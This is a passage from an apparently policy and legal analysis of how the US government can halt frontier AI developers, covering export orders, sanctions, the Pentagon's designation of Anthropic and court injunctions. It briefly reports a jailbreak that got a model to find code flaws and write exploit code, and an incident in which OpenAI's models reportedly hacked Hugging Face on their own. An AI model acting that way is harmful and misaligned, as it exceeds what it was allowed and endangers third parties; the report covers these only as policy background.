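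| The public using Fable 5 | About 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. If Anthropic can now distinguish between the two groups, a second, similar order would cut off only foreign customers.

The financial damage was probably modest, since customers could fall back on older models such as Opus 4.8. An order to withdraw every model for 18 days would have cost Anthropic up to $3.3 billion in revenue, based on its third-quarter average of about $183 million a day.

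The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and the company's American staff could still lawfully use the two models it had withdrawn. The order would therefore have been little use to a government that feared what an AI system might do inside the company.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The two sides disagree about how dangerous it was.

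*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He also said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

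Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had first complained to the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

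Anthropic's account is more convincing than the government's, because the company named the models it tested and the government has published no technical evidence. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. If its account is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from hackers, who could have used the other models.

Under the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's June 26 letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, cites a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

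### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter is private, and BIS can send one without inviting public comment. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

BIS had used these letters for years to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including some of Nvidia's products. They usually concerned specific buyers with suspected links to weapons programs, and public rules often followed, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The June letter was much broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

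Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there were public grounds for concern about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using the second provision against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

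### Whether using a model is an export

The deemed-export rule covers only the release of "technology" or source code. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. This suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

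The government's best reply is that a foreign company can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. It can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 an export, because the deemed-export rule already tolerates a similar risk with ordinary software. The rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

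The strength of the government's case depends on what it treats as the export. The table draws on Rozenshtein's analysis.

| What counts as the export | Who loses access | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to build or use a controlled item |
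| Any use of the model | All foreign users and staff | Weakest, because BIS has long treated remote use as a service |

The government could try IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, instead. Sanctions on Russia under that law already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

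A narrower order covering only the weights would be easier to defend in court. It would not affect customers, but it would shut out some of the foreign researchers who build the models, and losing them could hurt a developer more than two weeks of lost sales. Rozenshtein points out that the order might also exclude people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### The Legion lawsuit

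Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

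No public sign of a ruling had appeared by early December. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, so a judge may well decide there is nothing left to cancel. Legion could reply that the government might issue such an order again.

Export control decisions are also harder to challenge than most federal actions. Congress exempted them from the usual law on judicial review, so a company can argue only that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. This helps explain why Anthropic negotiated. It had its models back in 18 days, while its dispute with the Pentagon was still in court months after it began.

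### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies and shared their names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

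OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The request had delayed the public release by at least 12 days, two-thirds as long as the order against Anthropic lasted, and the government never had to defend its legal authority.

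### Executive Order 14409 and the charge of licensing

Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects government communications, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
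2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets the model.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

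Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the review is voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly favor a friendly company or demand changes to what a model says about politics before approving it.

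Officials have said a good deal that supports this charge. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that in October Michael, a senior Pentagon official who also sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate. In December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some leading models.

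The present system still differs from true licensing, because a developer that ignores a request breaks no law. The government would then have to send another letter, which a company with more to lose than Legion might fight. China has had a firmer system since August 2023, requiring companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

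Members of Congress from both parties have questioned how BIS acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, warned in CyberScoop of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process Congress has set out in law.

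### The NSA's request to pause research

The NSA reportedly tried a gentler approach in the fall by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on mathematics that could help break encryption. Both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a New York Times story about the request, which also called for any further work to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. Neither company confirmed the request, nor did the agency.

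In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Restricting access partly meets what the NSA reportedly wanted. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had stopped.

Officials can easily tell whether a company has withdrawn a public model, since its customers notice at once. To find out whether a few researchers are still running a mathematics project on the company's own chips, officials would need inspectors, informants or access to the computer logs, and a request gives them none of these.

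Export law would help only a little. It already covers technology for defeating encryption, so BIS could forbid the companies to share unpublished results with foreign staff. Such an order would have a stronger legal basis than the Fable 5 order, but American researchers could continue the work. In 1981 a panel of academics, formed at the NSA's urging, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and open research in the field kept growing. The NSA may want something stronger this time. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency is considering limits on such work.

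### Bills that would create a power to stop models

Four proposals in Congress would give the government explicit authority to shut down or block a model. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department could order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
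| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models | Introduced in the House on July 23, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | No advanced model could come out without the regulator's approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one built mainly around emergencies. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

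The FRONTIER Act began as a milder bill about audits, incident reports and risk assessments. It aimed in part to avoid a patchwork of US state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It still sets no binding federal safety standards.

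Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on November 19, would intervene most in the companies' internal operations. It would place government evaluators inside them and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended. It is also the only one of the four that would let the government limit the growth of capabilities, which the June order did not limit. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, near the end of the short run.

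If a clear law required the regulator to test a model and hear the developer before acting, the delay before the model is stopped (D) might grow from 90 minutes to weeks. A clear law would probably also lengthen the time the model stays stopped (S), because a judge would have less reason to overturn the order and the developer would have less to bargain with.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Without waiting for Congress, the administration's super intelligence task force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

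## Bank accounts, sanctions and the loss of customers

Anthropic could still pay its staff and suppliers while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026. A government freeze on its bank accounts would have stopped those payments. American officials can freeze a company's money within hours, but their legal grounds are much weaker when the company is American.

### From the order to the missed payment

Most sanctions freezes begin when the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the Treasury that runs sanctions, adds a company to a public list. American banks must then lock the company's accounts. Banks use software to check customers and payments against the list, so a large bank can act the same day. The company still owns the money, but the bank refuses withdrawals and holds the money in an account that earns interest. The bank must report the freeze to the Treasury within 10 business days.

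Banks have strong reasons to obey sanctions. A single forbidden payment, even an honest mistake, can bring a fine of more than $370,000 or twice the payment's value, whichever is larger. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling transactions linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, also protects a bank from lawsuits if it freezes too much in good faith. Banks therefore often drop customers they could lawfully keep, which is known as over-compliance.

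| Payment | How it fails | When |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The payroll firm cannot collect the wages from the company's account | Next payday, usually within two weeks |
| Cloud bills | Sanctions forbid the cloud company to accept payment or keep providing the service | Almost at once |
| Customers' card payments | The card processor holds the money or closes the account | Hours to days |
| Rent and electricity | The landlord or utility goes unpaid, and sanctions forbid it to continue without a license | Days to weeks |

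The Treasury can license exceptions to sanctions. It could let a developer pay its staff, security guards and electricity bills while forbidding it to rent more chips, which would limit the company's growth without leaving its model weights unguarded.

### The legal limits

IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An American developer's bank balance does not obviously qualify. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, such as Japan's SoftBank at OpenAI and Singapore's state fund GIC at Anthropic, and judges have read "any interest" broadly in terrorism cases. The developer would reply that shareholders own shares, not the company's cash. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs, so the Court may also resist a broad reading here.

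A domestic company also has constitutional rights. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the money of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether the charity was funding Hamas. A federal judge ruled in August 2009 that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant and given KindHearts a proper chance to respond, but by then the charity had been without its money for three and a half years. A federal appeals court also required a warrant in a similar case in 2011. A leading developer could probably get an emergency hearing within days or weeks.

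Prosecutors can instead use criminal law, which requires no foreign interest. After an indictment, a judge can freeze property that the company would forfeit if convicted. Before an indictment, a judge can freeze it for up to 14 days without notifying the company, or generally for up to 90 days if there is a hearing first. But prosecutors usually have to connect the money to the alleged crime. If they accused a developer of gaining $200 million by fraud, they would struggle to freeze the rest of a $131 billion reserve.

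Officials might also privately threaten banks to make them drop a developer. The Supreme Court limited this in 2024, when it let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed banks and insurers to drop the group because of its political views. Chinese police, by contrast, can freeze a suspect's deposits for renewable six-month periods without asking a judge.

### Canada's freeze of protesters' accounts

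In February 2022, protesters against Covid rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings with trucks. The Canadian government declared an emergency and ordered banks to stop serving people involved in the blockades. Police gave names to the banks, which needed no court order and could not be sued for complying in good faith. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so spouses lost access too.

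The order took effect on February 15 and ended on February 23, by which time banks had already released many of the accounts. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the emergency declaration was unreasonable and that parts of the financial order violated the Canadian constitution. A public inquiry had reached the opposite conclusion about the declaration in 2023. An appeals court upheld the Federal Court's ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the freeze. The political decision to end the emergency restored people's money in about a week, whereas relying on the courts would have taken years.

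### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The Trump administration has used IEEPA against staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague since February 2025, mainly over the court's investigations of Israelis and Americans. By the end of 2025 the administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. None of them was American, so IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest was easy to meet.

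Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, has described losing his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards. European banks were under no general duty to apply American sanctions, but they also closed or restricted accounts, because a bank that loses access to the dollar system can lose much of its international business. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denies ever suspending its services to the court as a whole.

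In September 2025, when Washington was considering sanctions on the whole institution, the court paid its staff the rest of the year's salaries in advance and looked for other suppliers of banking and software. A developer could also pay salaries early, since money already in employees' own accounts is harder to freeze. Paying Amazon in advance for computing would help much less, because sanctions would forbid Amazon to provide the service even if it had already been paid.

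### How long the cash would last

For money, reserve time is easy to calculate:

R = cash ÷ net monthly outflow

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Its revenue was about $10 billion. The loss is adjusted to exclude $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash leaving the company. Still, dividing the loss by three gives a rough outflow of $3.6 billion a month.

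OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If it received all of that in cash and had no other money, it would have had about $101 billion left at the end of September, after its losses since March. Anthropic is in a stronger position. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), it had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11 percent. The third-quarter figures imply costs of about $5 billion a month.

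| Situation | Usable cash | Monthly outflow | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, customers paying | $131 billion | None at present | No limit from cash |
| Anthropic, no revenue | $131 billion | $5.0 billion | 26 months |
| OpenAI, customers paying | $101 billion | $3.6 billion | 28 months |
| OpenAI, no revenue | $101 billion | $7.0 billion | 14 months |
| Anthropic, nine-tenths of its cash frozen, no revenue | $13.1 billion | $5.0 billion | Under 3 months |
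| Either company, all accounts frozen | 0 | Any | Until the next bill |

Counting all of Anthropic's operating costs, not just computing, reduces the earlier estimate from 23 quarters to about nine. Both companies' costs are rising, so even the new figures are probably too high. A large reserve protects a company that loses customers or investors, but not one whose accounts are frozen. Moving the money into Treasury bills or investment funds would not help much, since a bank or broker usually holds those for the company.

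Companies that lose money are also vulnerable to measures weaker than an account freeze. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors would hesitate to send billions of dollars to a company that might soon be sanctioned, so a credible threat of sanctions could delay the money.

### Foreign accounts and cryptocurrency

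A developer could move some money abroad before a dispute began. An American bank's foreign branches must obey US sanctions, so the account would have to be at a foreign-owned bank and preferably in a currency other than the dollar. Even then, the ICC staff's experience suggests the bank might close the account. Prosecutors can also ask a friendly government to freeze it, and a judge can order the company's managers to return the money to the United States.

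Bitcoin is harder to freeze because an owner who controls the secret key can pay without a bank. During the Canadian emergency, police sent lists of digital wallets to exchanges, but supporters still handed truckers part of roughly C$1 million in donated bitcoin. Stablecoins, tokens that track the value of the dollar, offer less protection because the main issuers can disable the tokens in a particular wallet.

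Anthropic would need about $5 billion worth of cryptocurrency every month. Some employees might accept it, but Amazon, Google and the local utility would break the law by taking any form of payment from a sanctioned company.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also try to reduce a developer's income by telling customers to leave. The Pentagon tried this in February 2026 after a dispute over how it could use Claude.

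American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.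 Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, a deadline that would have fallen around September 1.

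The formal designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product or system |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
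| Early ruling | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the company had no fair chance to respond and did not fit the law's definition of a risk. An email from Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, weakened the government's case. He had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2, but two days later he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty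 the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but would not interfere with the Pentagon's choice of suppliers during a war. In September the majority ruled that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply operating or controlling something skillfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading,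 a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce contract terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice the law required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing.

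The designation has done little visible damage to Anthropic's total sales. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Williams reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. The company raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger competition and disappointing models. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15 percent of the company's recent annualized revenue.

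These figures don't measure the effect Hegseth's original order could have had, because Lin suspended it after 27 days. Anthropic told her that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Those estimates may be too low. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all do business with the military, so under a literal ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, the company would have lost its rented chips as well as its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead said within about a week that Claude would remain available for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could wait for the courts because Hegseth's post, unlike a Treasury sanction, carried no clear penalty for ignoring it, and Lin later found that he had no authority to order such a boycott.

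## Court orders, receivership and seizure

The Pentagon acted against Anthropic and defended itself in court afterwards. A government can also go to a judge first. This usually takes longer, but a cloud company or utility is much less likely to ignore a judge's order than a defense secretary's social media post.

### From complaint to injunction

The government starts by filing a complaint alleging that the developer is breaking, or is about to break, a particular law. This may be the hardest step, because no American statute forbids building superhuman AI. Government lawyers would have to rely on something like export, pollution or antitrust law. They might also cite an 1895 case in which no statute specifically allowed the government to sue, but the Supreme Court still upheld an order against railway strikers who had stopped the mail and interstate trade.

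If the harm can't wait for a hearing, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing from the developer. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can generally renew it once. Both sides then argue over a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. The judge considers whether the government is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which side the order would hurt more, and what the public interest requires.

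In March 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It won a temporary order and, 17 days later, a preliminary injunction. It dropped the case in September after other people published similar information.

An injunction against a company also binds its officers and employees, and any outsiders who know about the order and actively help the company break it. If a judge ordered Anthropic to stop a training run, Amazon would risk punishment if it knew about the order and still supplied chips for the run.

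| Step | What the judge must find | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Irreparable harm would occur before a hearing | Hours to days after the complaint |
| Preliminary injunction | The four considerations favor the government | Two weeks to three months |
| Contempt | Clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a clear order | Days to more than a year after the breach |
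| Fines | The amount is likely to make the company obey | From a deadline the judge sets, often within days |
| Jail for officers | The officer is able to obey and refuses | As soon as the contempt hearing ends |
| Receiver | Milder measures have failed or would fail | Same day in some fraud cases, often years otherwise |

### Contempt and a fine that doubles daily

A company that disobeys an order can be in contempt of court. *In re Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023) sets out the steps for civil contempt, which is used to make someone obey. The judge issues an order, finds that the company has disobeyed it and threatens a penalty, then imposes the penalty if the company still doesn't comply.

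In the case before Pan's court, prosecutors served Twitter on January 19, 2023, with a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's account. Twitter missed the January 27 deadline because it objected, on free-speech grounds, to a separate order that kept the warrant secret. The trial judge refused to let it wait for a ruling on that objection, and on February 7 gave it until 5 p.m. that day to comply, with a fine of $50,000 for the first day after that, doubling every day. Twitter finished handing over the data two days later and owed $350,000.

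If the fine starts at $1 million instead, the fine for day *n* is 2ⁿ⁻¹ million dollars, and the total by the end of that day is 2ⁿ − 1 million dollars.

| Day | Fine for that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $31 million |
| 8 | $128 million | $255 million |
| 11 | $1.024 billion | $2.047 billion |
| 14 | $8.192 billion | $16.383 billion |
| 17 | $65.536 billion | $131.071 billion |

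By day 17 the total would slightly exceed the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026.

An appeals court would probably not allow the fine to grow that far. Pan wrote that a doubling fine would generally be improper without a limit on the daily amount, and upheld Twitter's partly because the company had never objected to the formula. With a limit of $100 million a day, the fine would total about $35.9 billion after a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and operating margin imply a profit of about $20 million a day, so it would lose about $80 million a day after paying the capped fine. Its cash would last about four and a half years, much longer than the short run. A judge facing a company that thought it was close to superhuman AI would therefore need a much higher limit or a different kind of pressure.

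### Apple's contempt finding

Companies seldom defy a court openly. More often, a company claims to comply while defeating the order's purpose, as Apple did after the game maker Epic sued it. In September 2021 a California judge ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. The order took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed.

Apple (2026), the company's petition to the Supreme Court, includes the appeals court's account of how Apple responded. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them, instead of its usual 30 percent. It knew that processing a payment elsewhere would cost app makers more than the 3 percent they saved. Apple also added a warning screen, which its staff had discussed making "scarier".

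On April 30, 2025, the judge held Apple in contempt, banned all commissions on these purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation. That December, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but not the permanent ban on commissions, because a civil contempt penalty must end when the company obeys, and Apple had no way to end this one. A fixed punishment for past disobedience is criminal contempt, which requires the procedures of a criminal trial.

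The US Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether a judge can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction. Apple argues that it could not be in contempt for charging a commission when the order never mentioned commissions. The Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists oral argument for January 11, 2027.

Their answer matters for orders about AI, because technical terms leave much room for argument. If a judge forbids a developer to train a more capable model, the developer might instead improve the software that lets thousands of copies of its current model work together. If Apple wins, the judge might have to write a new order to cover that software, and the developer could then look for another gap. Even under the present rule, more than 15 months passed between the order against Apple taking effect and the contempt finding. A fast-moving developer could train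 several new models in that time.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Judges can act faster when an order is simple. The New York Times and other newspapers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted it to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations that might be evidence. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang had rejected a similarly broad request in January, but OpenAI had since given no assurance that it would save the logs without an order.

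OpenAI's June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), called the preservation order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. A more senior judge refused to change the order on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). The duty to save new conversations ended on September 26, after 136 days. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

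Wang went further in March 2026, ordering OpenAI to hand over 88 million chat logs and parts of its president's journal, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

OpenAI obeyed the preservation order while fighting it, but the burden was fairly small. The company needed more storage and lost some of its users' trust, while its products and research continued. An order to stop training would give managers a much stronger reason to resist.

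### Jail and receivership

A judge can jail company officers who are able to carry out a court order but refuse. Officers jailed for civil contempt are released once they obey, but can be held for many years. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for refusing to produce $2.5 million in a divorce case, and never produced it. If only one specific act is needed, such as switching off a model, the judge can instead appoint someone else to do it at the company's expense.

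In a receivership, a judge replaces the company's managers with a receiver, who answers to the judge and can take over the company's bank accounts, contracts and property, and hire or dismiss staff. Judges treat this as a last resort, but they can move quickly when they think managers are stealing or hiding assets. In February 2009 a Texas judge appointed a receiver over Stanford Financial on the day the SEC accused its owner of a multibillion-dollar fraud. The receiver closed the business and spent years recovering money for investors.

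Running an institution is much harder than closing it. Prisoners sued California in 2001 over poor medical care. A federal judge later found that the care was so poor that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. The state agreed to reforms but failed to deliver them. The judge decided on a receivership in 2005, and a receiver took over the prisons' medical system in April 2006. He could set aside some state rules and raise the pay of doctors and nurses. Preventable deaths fell, though spending rose sharply. In 2008 the state refused to pay for part of a building program, and the second receiver asked the judge to hold the governor in contempt. The first prison regained control of its medical care only in 2015, and the receivership was still in place ten years later.

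The four years between the lawsuit and the judge's decision are the closest parallel to a government's dealings with an AI developer. Because the state cooperated poorly but was not openly defiant, the judge tried milder remedies first. A developer could gain a similar delay by promising reforms.

### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

OpenAI is more exposed to state officials than most developers because a charity controls it. That charity, the original OpenAI, is a Delaware nonprofit with its main operations in California. State attorneys general oversee charities and can sue to stop them from misusing their assets. They can also ask a judge to remove directors who betray the charity's purpose.

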